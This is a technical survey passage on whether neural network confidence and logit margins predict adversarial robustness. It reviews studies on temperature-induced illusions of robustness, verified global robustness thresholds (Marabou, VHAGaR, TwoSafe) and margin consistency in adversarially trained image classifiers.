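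Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks, also make fragile predictions. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to several image collections, using adversarial training on 16 images per class. Before they added their own method, the model classified 89.5% of pet photographs correctly, but only 20.3% after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 1/255. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 22.7% for photographs of textures, and from 95.0% to 64.6% for everyday objects.

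Li and colleagues call a prediction "correct but fragile" when the correct option leads by only a small logit margin. An accuracy figure counts these predictions as correct, but a user could detect the fragility from their margins. The work is therefore evidence that accuracy hides fragility, not that high confidence does. Their margin-based training method gave mixed results. On multiple-choice questions with added typos, distracting text or changed formatting, it raised language models' accuracy on the answer option they handled worst in most comparisons, in one case from 63.8% to 68.6%. On attacked images, it changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, it had only slightly reduced the wrong-option probability that it penalises, so the image experiments were a weak test of whether wider margins protect against attacks.

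### When extreme confidence makes attacks fail

Confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then changed only its temperature and ran four standard attacks that alter words or characters. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.0% in every row, because temperature never changes a decision.

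| Model under attack | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Very low temperature | 99.98% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Very low temperature, attacker calibrates | 99.98% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Very high temperature | 50.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Very high temperature, attacker tunes | 50.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

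Under three of the four attacks, the overconfident model appeared about three times as robust as the original. The gain can't be real, since the two models classify every possible text identically. These attacks try changes and keep the ones that most reduce the probability of the predicted class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, most changes make no useful difference to it, so the search has nothing to guide it. The same happens when both classes have a probability of almost exactly 0.5.

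To correct for this, the attacker makes a copy of the model, calibrates its temperature on labelled examples and searches for adversarial examples on the copy. Any text that changes the copy's prediction also changes the original's, because both models predict the same classes. Calibration removed nearly all of the overconfident model's apparent advantage. It worked less well on the underconfident model, so Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which an attack succeeded most often.

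The illusion of robustness can arise unintentionally. Raina and colleagues found that a gradient-normalising step in one published form of adversarial training made the model extremely confident. The model's accuracy under the four attacks fell from 39–67% to 18–32% once the attacker calibrated their copy of the model. Other defences had already failed in a similar way. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced new attacks that succeeded every time.

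Studies that measure robustness with attacks may therefore find a correlation between confidence and robustness that doesn't exist. An attack gets the least useful signal where confidence is closest to 1, so it may overestimate the robust radii of a model's most confident predictions. Searching on logits or on a calibrated copy of the model reduces this risk, and using a complete verifier avoids it.

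Multiplying the logits after training enlarges the margins without adding robustness, but changing the temperature during training can add robustness because it can change the decision boundaries. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 throughout training, so the logits had to be further apart to reach a low loss. Even after the attacker calibrated the model, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training without the high temperature. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 35.2%. Ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point.

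### Why rankings survive the temperature argument

The temperature argument refutes the use of absolute confidence thresholds, but not the use of rankings by logit margin. Dividing all logits by T divides every logit margin by T, so the order of the margins within one model stays the same. If wider margins went with larger radii before, they still do. The same is true when logits grow during training, to the extent that the growth multiplies all the margins by a common factor.

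With more than two classes, this defence applies to the logit margin but not always to confidence. For example, an input with logits of 1, 0 and −20 has a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, while an input with logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 has a larger margin, 1.5, but a lower confidence, 0.69. Halving the temperature doubles the margins to 2 and 3, which keeps their order, but changes the confidences to 0.88 and 0.91, which reverses theirs. A user who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on temperature can use the margin.

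The logistic example compares two models with different weights, but it also leaves rankings intact, because within either model a more confident prediction always has a larger radius. The same is true of Asante and colleagues' construction, where every input's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by n. Both examples show only that the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

Confidence can rank inputs in the wrong order of robustness only if the model's steepness differs from place to place. Suppose a network with one input feature has a logit gap that rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 5 at x = 5, stays at 5 until x = 9.95 and then falls to 0 at x = 10, beyond which the other class wins. At x = 3 the gap is 3, the confidence is 0.95 and the radius is 3. At x = 9.9 the gap is 5, the confidence is 0.993 and the radius is 0.1. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, and changing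 the temperature wouldn't correct the order.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, prove that a margin threshold can perfectly separate robust from non-robust predictions at every perturbation budget if, and only if, the model has margin consistency, meaning that ranking inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by radius. The threshold still has to come from measurements on the model in question. They also point out that a Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee the same order. It caps the margin at a given distance from the boundary, but an input far from the boundary may have a margin well below its cap. For example, if the margin can't exceed the radius, one input may have a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.9 while another has a radius of 2 and a margin of 0.5.

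Indirect evidence is mixed on whether trained networks come close to margin consistency. Kalita and Singh found that predictions with wider margins tended to stay the same under more of the mild image changes they tested. They describe this stability as mostly a restatement of confidence. But those changes are not worst-case perturbations, and their size is a poor guide to their effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images about half as far in ℓ2 as a 10% increase in brightness, yet it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness increase.

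Asante and colleagues tested whether margins can identify the training images that most need adversarial training. They applied adversarial training to only 20% of the images in each batch, then measured accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31.9% when they chose images by margin, 32.0% when they chose at random, and 38.5% when they chose the images whose logits changed most under edits such as flipping and cropping. Margins did better than random choice on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. An image can be useful for training without being close to a boundary, so the experiment doesn't measure margin consistency directly. Ngnawé and colleagues did measure it, and found strong agreement between the two rankings in most of the adversarially trained networks they tested. They caution that differences in radius may mean little for a model with no accuracy under attack, because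 all its predictions are close to a boundary.

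## The case for trusting confidence only above a proved threshold

The simplest robustness guarantee for a whole model would be that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. No model that assigns more than one class on a continuous input space can satisfy it, because some inputs always lie right next to a decision boundary.

A confidence condition makes the guarantee achievable by requiring only that no change within ε can flip a prediction whose confidence is above a threshold, κ. Every input within ε of a differently classified input must then have a confidence of κ or less, so a band of low confidence at least ε wide must run along each side of every decision boundary. A neural network can have such a band because its confidence changes continuously. A tree ensemble's scores jump, so inputs on opposite sides of a single split can receive confident but contradictory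 predictions.

On this view, a confidence score is evidence of robustness only after someone has proved that the band exists throughout the input space. The user can then check each prediction by comparing its confidence with κ.

### Training a model to satisfy the condition

Chen, Liao and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind for classifiers that detect spam and other abuse in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). They wanted a guarantee for every input because robustness measured on test data may not hold when the data change, and attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set.

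The high-confidence property distinguishes features that an attacker can change easily from those that take money or effort to change. For example, a Twitter user can easily change the length of their profile description, but gaining followers is harder. If the classifier gives an account at least a 0.98 probability of being malicious, changing the easy features must not make it classify the account as benign. In the Twitter experiments, the attacker could change any one of the easy features, but not several together.

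This property differs from robustness to small perturbations because the attacker may set the chosen feature to any value. It also covers only "malicious" predictions, so a confident "benign" may still flip to "malicious".

A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln 49, about 3.89, and the decision boundary is at a score of 0. The property therefore holds if no permitted change can lower the score by 3.89 or more, and Chen and colleagues enforce this stronger limit during training. Their model is a set of rules, each of which adds a fixed value to the score when all its conditions hold. One rule, from a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, adds −1.99 if a site doesn't use WebAssembly and runs at most one background worker. Any tree ensemble fits this form, with one rule per leaf. Training repeats four steps:

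1. The program adds a tree to the model, which improves accuracy but may break the property.
2. A verifier looks for a pair of inputs that violates the property. It represents each threshold test by a variable that is 0 or 1, with separate variables for the two inputs, and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input and the program goes back to step 1.
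3. If the solver finds a violating pair, the program adds a constraint. The rules that are active on the confident input may add up to at most 3.89 more than the rules that are active on the altered one.
4. The program retrains the model for one pass through the data under all the constraints collected so far, and goes back to step 2.

An ordinary boosted-tree model trained with XGBoost violated the property on both Twitter tasks, even at a confidence of 0.98. Training for the property removed every violation but reduced accuracy. For spam accounts, the detection rate fell from 87.0% to 86.1% and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For spam links, detection fell from 99.0% to 97.6% and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 5.4%. A model without the cheap features detected only 79.9% of spam links. Although the models were small, with ten trees of depth five at most, training with verified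 properties took a median of 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost.

Another property from the same work does concern small perturbations. It limits how far the score can move when every feature changes by a small fraction of its standard deviation, which implies a confidence threshold. In the spam-account model, changing every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation moves the score by at most 5, so no such change can flip a prediction with a score above 5, or a confidence above 0.993. In the spam-link model, features could change by up to 1.5 standard deviations and the score by up to 15, which gives a threshold of 0.9999997.

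### Proving a threshold for a network that already exists

Athavale and colleagues brought the confidence condition to neural networks in 2024. They define a network as globally robust for a confidence κ and a tolerance ε if the following holds for every pair of inputs x and x′:

if each feature of x′ is within its tolerance of the same feature of x, and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

The distance between numerical values is the ordinary one. Two different categories, such as two marital statuses, are 1 apart, so a perturbation within a tolerance below 1 cannot change a category.

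Most verifiers can't check this statement directly because it compares two runs of a network, and they analyze only one run at a time. Self-composition joins two copies of the network, with identical weights but separate inputs, into one larger network. The verifier then searches for two inputs within the tolerance of each other for which the first copy's confidence is above κ and the copies predict different classes. If no such inputs exist, κ is a safe threshold. Athavale and colleagues ran this search with Marabou, a complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex, using a separate query for each class.

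Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, and softmax is curved. The researchers therefore replaced the sigmoid in their bounds on confidence with 35 straight segments that are never off by more than 0.005. With two classes the upper and lower bounds coincide, but with n classes they can be as far apart as

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

which is 0.171 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a three-class network above a confidence of 0.95, for example, a user has to run the search at 0.95 − 0.171, or about 0.78, and find no counterexample.

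This error limits the method to classifiers with few classes. The soundness proof applies only where the approximated confidence is above 0.5, so the lowest threshold the method can certify is 0.5 plus the error. That threshold is 0.67 for three classes and 0.83 for five. For ten classes it is 1, which softmax never reaches, so the method can't certify anything useful.

Raising the confidence threshold κ can only remove inputs from those the property covers, so if one threshold is safe, every higher one is too. A binary search can therefore find the lowest safe threshold to the nearest 0.05. It starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards 1 if the verifier finds a counterexample.

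### Small perturbations and changed attributes

Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four tabular datasets. The networks predict whether a loan applicant is a good risk (German Credit), whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a student will pass the bar exam (Law School), and how likely a defendant is to reoffend (COMPAS). COMPAS has three classes, and the others have two.

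For German Credit, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust for confidences above 0.75, in a binary search that took 45 seconds. For Adult, Law School and COMPAS, Marabou proved robustness for confidences above 0.5. If 0.5 was the value given to the search for COMPAS, the three-class error means the proof covers only confidences above 0.67.

The same method can test fairness by checking whether a decision can change when a sensitive attribute changes and the other features stay within their tolerances. For German Credit, Marabou proved that changing gender or age never flips a decision made with confidence above 0.5. For COMPAS, it found a defendant whose predicted class changed with ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99, and it proved the decisions stable only at 0.999, after nearly three hours. The 0.99 was again subject to the softmax error, and the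 network's confidence was 0.969 when the researchers ran it on the counterexample. Ethnicity can therefore flip a decision made with confidence of 0.969 but none above 0.999, and it is not known whether it can flip decisions between those values.

The fairness result doesn't contradict the robustness proof for COMPAS, because replacing one ethnicity with another is not a small perturbation. Together, the two results show how much a threshold depends on the kind of change it covers. A user who knew only that a threshold of 0.5 or 0.67 was safe for small numerical changes would be badly wrong to rely on it when an attribute had been recorded incorrectly.

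### The lowest safe margin

Thresholds can also apply to the logit margin, which avoids softmax. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the smallest margin above which no permitted change can flip a prediction. They compute it separately for each class and each class it might flip to, because some confusions are much easier to cause than others. In one digit classifier, blacking out a square of 5 × 5 pixels at the centre can't turn a 5 into a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a change from 5 to 0 requires a margin above 13.

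Their tool, VHAGaR, also joins two copies of the network. It represents each ReLU node in each copy by a variable that is 0 or 1 and gives the problem to an optimisation solver. Each flipped prediction the solver finds raises the lower limit on the threshold, and each proof reduces the upper limit. A user who runs out of time can stop the solver and safely use the upper limit.

VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. It removes variables by identifying nodes that must have the same value in both copies. For example, if the perturbation blacks out one corner of an image, these include every node that doesn't depend on that corner. It also begins with an attack that changes both the original image and the perturbation to look for the highest margin that still allows a flip. Given up to three hours, VHAGaR typically left a gap of about two percentage points between its upper and lower limits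 on that margin. Marabou's upper limits were higher than any margin the networks could produce, so they were uninformative.

The table shows results for ℓ∞ perturbations of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The last two columns are percentages of the largest margin that any input can produce, averaged over classes.

| Network | Neurons | Budget | Lowest safe margin | Largest margin in the dataset |
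|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% |

For both networks tested at a budget of 0.1, the safe margin was on average larger than any margin in the dataset. The guarantee for those networks is true, but the inputs it applies to include hardly any real images. At 0.05, some real images had margins above the safe margin for the adversarially trained network and the largest network. For the other two networks, the solver left too wide a range for the safe margin to tell whether any real images exceed it.

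These thresholds are high partly because they have to cover every possible image, including meaningless noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen searched for flips starting from 70,000 images in the dataset, the largest margin they overcame in the adversarially trained network at 0.1 was 42% of the maximum, compared with 80% when they searched over all inputs. Some of the difference may arise because the dataset search was weaker, and some may come from inputs that no camera would produce. They point out that nobody has a formal description of meaningful images that could restrict the property to them. The threshold may therefore be much too cautious for a user who expects only ordinary photographs, although an attacker who can submit any file isn't limited to those.

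A margin can also be a more practical threshold than a confidence. In the largest network, the maximum margin averages 147, so a safe margin of 25% of that is about 37. A confidence threshold that guaranteed this margin would differ from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the smallest difference from 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. The adversarially trained network has an average maximum margin of only 3.3, so its confidence can't get much above 0.96 on any input. A confidence threshold of 0.99 would therefore reject every prediction from that network while accepting many unsafe ones from the largest network.

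### When both predictions must be confident

The 2024 definition treats the two inputs differently, since only one of them has to be confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call it asymmetric and propose a weaker, symmetric version:

if x and x′ are within ε of each other, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

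The symmetric property allows a small change to flip a confident prediction only if the new prediction's confidence is at or below the threshold τ.

Their example is a model with one input, x, and two logits, x and 0. It predicts class 0 when x is zero or more and class 1 otherwise. With τ = 0.75, a prediction is confident if x is more than ln 3, about 1.10, from zero. Confident predictions of different classes are therefore more than 2 ln 3, about 2.20, apart, so with ε = 1.5 the symmetric property holds, but the asymmetric property fails. At x = 1.1 the model predicts class 0 with a confidence just above 0.75, but at x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, it predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.60.

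The asymmetric property requires a low-confidence band 1.5 wide on each side of the boundary, and so a threshold of 0.82, the sigmoid of 1.5. The symmetric property needs a band only 1.5 wide in total, or 0.75 on each side, so a threshold of 0.68 is enough.

The panda photograph shows the same difference in a real network. With a threshold of 0.9, the original and altered images violate the asymmetric property, because the network is confident that the altered image is a gibbon but classifies the nearly identical original as a panda. They don't violate the symmetric property, because the network's confidence in "panda" is below the threshold.

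The symmetric property suits a system that rejects every prediction with confidence at or below τ, perhaps by sending it to a person. An attacker who makes a small change to an accepted input can get it rejected, but can't get the system to accept it as a different class. But the attacker can still change an input that the system would have rejected so that the system accepts it with the wrong class, as with the panda. The asymmetric property rules this out too, because if the altered input's confidence is above τ, every input within ε of it, including the original, has the same predicted class. Only the asymmetric property guarantees that no change within ε can flip a prediction with confidence above τ.

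Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe, a verifier for both properties. It calculates ranges that contain every value the network could produce, rather than searching for exact values, and tracks the difference between the two copies as a separate quantity. Subtracting one copy's range from the other's would give a much wider result, because the two copies' approximation errors would add up even where the copies behave almost identically.

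TwoSafe describes the two inputs using a shared variable, which keeps their difference within the budget. For a feature between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, it writes the two values as 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c, where a, b and c each vary from −1 to 1. Either value can be anything from 0 to 1, but their difference, 0.05(b − c), is never more than 0.1. If the resulting ranges are too wide to settle the property, TwoSafe splits the range of one of these variables in half and checks each half.

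TwoSafe also replaces the approximation of softmax with a condition on the margin. A prediction with a confidence above τ must have a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so the verifier checks every prediction with such a margin. With more than two classes, some of these predictions have a confidence below τ, for example as low as 0.69 with five classes and τ = 0.9. The proof therefore covers more predictions than it needs to, which makes it harder to find but still valid. To avoid false alarms, TwoSafe reports a counterexample only after running the network on it.

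The researchers gave each run two hours. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property; they tried none below 0.6. LHC is a network that classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU nodes | Budget | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
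| Law School | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Most of the thresholds are low enough to be useful, but most of the budgets are tiny. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so 0.001 is a two-thousandth of the range and 0.01 is a two-hundredth. At the larger budget, TwoSafe found two confident, contradictory predictions at a threshold of 0.6 and could neither prove nor disprove either property at 0.7 or 0.8. The ACAS Xu proof also covers only a small region of the possible flight situations.

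The 2024 method produced a proof only for the Law School network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or returned counterexamples that the researchers checked and found to be false.

### Thresholds that no input reaches

A network is trivially robust above a threshold that its confidence can never exceed, because there are no predictions to check. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an underconfident network could pass this way, and their German Credit result may be an example. They describe the network as robust above 0.75 for all input distances. At a large enough distance, any input can be changed into any other, including one of the opposite class. The network predicts both classes, since the verifier found flips at lower thresholds. So if the claim holds literally at all distances, no input can have a confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee applies to no predictions.

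The proofs for Adult and Law School at a threshold of 0.5 raise a different doubt. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so this threshold exempts only exact ties. The property is then almost the same as plain global robustness, which fails wherever a decision boundary exists, so a network can satisfy it only if changes in the numerical features never alter its decision. Because the sigmoid is approximated, the proofs may apply only above about 0.51, which would allow a boundary if confidence rose extremely slowly on both sides of it. In either case, these networks are robust because they hardly respond to the features that the test changes, so the proofs are little evidence about networks that do respond.

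Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, checked directly for empty guarantees. Their networks consist of logic gates, such as AND and XOR, that each take two bits and return one. Each class has its own block of output gates. The network predicts the class with the most active gates, and its confidence is that class's share of all the active output gates. For example, if one class has 95 active gates and the other has 5, the confidence is 0.95. Because every value in the network is a bit, a solver for logical formulas can check two copies of the network exactly, without having to approximate a softmax.

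The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and used four of the same kinds of tabular data, plus a version of Adult with five income classes. Kresse and colleagues divided each numerical feature into at most 20 intervals and measured the budget by how many intervals a value could move. After each binary search for a safe threshold, they used the solver to check whether any input reached it. In the fairness tests, some input always did. In the robustness tests on Adult, no input reached the threshold when values could move by four or five intervals, so those guarantees applied to no inputs. With five income classes, some networks had inputs that reached it. The check adds only a small query about a single copy of the network, and without it, a reader can't tell from a table of proved thresholds whether a network is robust or just never confident.

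TwoSafe runs a simpler check on the centres of the ranges it has already calculated. The check found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu guarantees may not apply to any inputs.

Requiring at least one input to exceed the threshold is a weak test, because that input may be noise. The share of ordinary predictions above the threshold would be more useful, but none of these verification studies reports it as a main result. The comparison with dataset images in VHAGaR's tests comes closest, and in some of those tests no real image reached the safe margin.

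### What the proofs cost

Verifying two copies of a network is much harder than verifying one, because it doubles the number of ReLU nodes and squares the number of combinations of their states. The verifier must also cover all or much of the input space, instead of a small neighbourhood. The largest network in these tests has about 2,000 neurons, and its inputs are small greyscale images. Verifiers of local robustness handle much larger networks, but each proof applies to only one input.

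Higher thresholds are less useful but faster to prove, because they exclude more of the input space and leave the verifier less to check. For ACAS Xu, TwoSafe took 182 seconds to prove the asymmetric property at 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and it ran out of time at 0.6. Training also affects verification time. The HAR network was quick to verify for its size at the smallest budget, but its designers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier.

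Networks with a known Lipschitz constant can avoid the limit on size, even with billions of parameters. The constant applies to the whole input space, so no search is needed to find a threshold that holds throughout it. Athavale and colleagues note that an earlier method uses such constants to reject any input whose top two class scores are too close.

For these networks too, more predictions often pass a margin threshold than a confidence threshold. In Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 1, the confidence threshold for changes of up to 0.14 is 0.55, well above the network's average confidence. Yet more than half of the test images have a wide enough margin to be certified.

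A proved threshold applies only to the version of the model it was proved for. If a developer recalibrates a two-class network by halving its temperature, a threshold of 0.75 has to rise to 0.90 to cover the same predictions. Retraining moves the decision boundaries, so it requires a new proof.

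## Does confidence rank a neural network's predictions by robustness?

Most neural networks in use have neither a proved threshold nor a known Lipschitz constant, but their users might still be able to use confidence to rank predictions by robustness. For example, an operator with time to check only one prediction in twenty would want to check the ones that a small input change could most easily flip. The operator can pick these by confidence if lower confidence goes with a smaller robust radius, even without knowing how large any radius is.

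Confidence can rank predictions correctly by robustness as long as the network's steepness doesn't vary too much between inputs. For example, a prediction with a margin of 10 has a larger radius than one with a margin of 2 unless the first margin falls at least five times as fast as the second on the way to the nearest decision boundary.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) proves a local version of the Lipschitz certificate, in which the limit on steepness has to hold only around the input. Khazem's training method tries to widen margins and reduce steepness together, and it raised one network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 39.9% to 43.5%. But Khazem estimates steepness from random noise, which can miss the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

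### Margin consistency

As Ngnawé and colleagues proved, a margin threshold can separate robust from non-robust predictions perfectly at every budget if, and only if, the model has margin consistency. Formally, this means that for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

radius(x₁) ≤ radius(x₂) if and only if margin(x₁) ≤ margin(x₂)

This condition is sufficient. For a finite set of inputs and a budget ε, the non-robust inputs are those with a radius of at most ε, and the threshold can be the margin of the one with the largest radius. The other non-robust inputs have radii no larger than this one's, so their margins are at or below the threshold. Robust inputs have larger radii, so their margins are above it.

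To see that this order is necessary, suppose it fails for one pair of inputs. A has a margin of 3 and a radius of 0.05, while B has a margin of 4 and a radius of 0.01. At a budget of 0.02, A is robust and B is vulnerable. Any threshold high enough to flag B also flags A, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

A single reversed pair therefore violates the property, and no trained network is likely to have it exactly. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to measure how close a network comes. τ is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.74 means the rankings agree on the order of 87% of pairs.

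### Rankings in adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, all adversarially trained. They estimated the radius of each of the 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches at any distance for the nearest input of a different class. They counted an image as vulnerable if its estimated radius was at most 8/255, and tested whether a low margin identified the vulnerable images. They also ran smaller sets of tests on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, and on networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, with a budget of 0.5.

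In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images that a threshold wrongly flags when it is set high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Networks | τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
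| CIFAR-10, margin-maximising training | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary-dynamics training | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, 10 networks | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

In 30 of the 32 main networks, the logit margin is a good guide to which predictions an attack can flip most easily. The highest correlation is 0.86 in the paper's text and 0.85 in its detailed results. These results are the best evidence that confident predictions are more robust, although the logit margin can rank inputs differently from confidence.

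The two exceptions came from training methods that work directly on the distance between inputs and the decision boundary. The network with boundary-dynamics training kept 63.9% of its predictions correct under attack, the third-highest figure among the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so a network can be robust without its margins ranking predictions well. This kind of training doesn't always produce a poor ranking, though, since a margin-maximising network trained against ℓ2 perturbations had a τ of 0.66.

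For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the radius from the features in the last hidden layer. They estimated the radii of 5,000 training images by attacking them, then used 4,000 of the images for training and 1,000 for validation. Scoring images by predicted radius instead of logit margin raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 in one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other. At the threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images, the share of robust images flagged fell from 83% to 51% in the first network and 33% in the second. The features of these networks evidently contained information about distance that the logit margin lacked.

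Ngnawé and colleagues suggest why predictions with larger margins are usually more robust. The last layer of a network is linear, so the distance from an image's features to the boundary between two classes is the difference between the classes' logits divided by a length that is fixed for that pair. In the networks they studied, this length varied little between pairs, and using the exact distance instead of the margin changed the results only slightly. If the earlier layers preserve distances near the boundary, up to a common scale, the margin is proportional to the radius. In support of this, they found that radii correlate with distances between features, and that those distances correlate with margins. They warn that the link between margin and radius may weaken if training continues long after the network stops making mistakes on its training data, because the features of each class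 then gather around a single point.

All these radii are upper bounds, since an attack may miss a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction. As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were classified correctly and had an estimated radius above 8/255 with the share that stayed correctly classified under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two shares differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Large errors at 8/255 are therefore unlikely, unless both methods miss the same perturbations. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated among predictions with wide margins, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

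### Networks with standard training

Earlier studies looked at networks without adversarial training. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a different network for each dataset. They sorted the images into ten groups of equal size by the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. Average confidence and accuracy both rose from the most easily attacked group to the least easily attacked.

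Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the easily attacked images generally had the most overconfident predictions. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting.

These results suggest that confidence is somewhat informative about robustness even after standard training, but they don't establish how reliable it is for a single prediction. Qin and colleagues grouped images by radius and averaged the confidence within each group, whereas a user knows a prediction's confidence and wants to know its radius. If the most easily attacked group had an average confidence of 0.80, half of its images could still have a confidence of 0.99 and the other half 0.61.

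Confidence did not help rank the training images by robustness, because it was close to 100% for nearly all of them. Qin and colleagues therefore used attack distances, the size of the perturbation needed to change each prediction, to set a target confidence for each group of training images, with lower targets for easily attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average calibration error from 6.1 to 2.3 percentage points, while temperature scaling reduced it to 4.3.

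Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found a similar problem on MNIST. Most digits, including mislabelled ones, had a confidence of 0.999 or higher, so confidence barely distinguished them. On ImageNet, a harder task with a wider spread of confidences, the size of the perturbation needed for an attack to succeed correlated most strongly with confidence and with agreement among several models.

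The link also depends on which kind of robustness is measured. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) compares softmax probability with the chance that random noise leaves a prediction unchanged, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of varying robustness. It reports only a mild relationship, even in robust networks, and concludes that softmax probability is a poor substitute for measuring average-case robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues found stronger correlations, but they used logit margins and worst-case distances, so the two results don't conflict.

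### A guarantee for six mild changes

Kalita and Singh studied changes that could happen by accident. They rotated images by 2 degrees, raised brightness or contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred images slightly, and compressed them as JPEG files. They ran 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans, using networks from small convolutional ones to transformers.

Their results explain why the margin ranks predictions well under such changes. By their inequality, a prediction can flip only if its margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit change. In convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer trained on the new task, the length of the logit change had almost no correlation with the margin (−0.02). The logits moved about as far for images with wide margins as for images with narrow ones, so the predictions with narrow margins flipped first.

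This also explains why testing an image's stability added little to what its confidence already showed about whether the prediction was wrong. In the same convolutional networks, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.876. The stability score, which combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how much its confidence changes, reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit change predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515).

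Kalita and Singh turned the inequality into a rule that certifies predictions from one run of the network. The user applies all six changes to each of 1,000 images, which need no labels, and records √2 times the largest logit change for each image. For an error level β of 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. The rule certifies the prediction for a new image if the image's margin is above the threshold.

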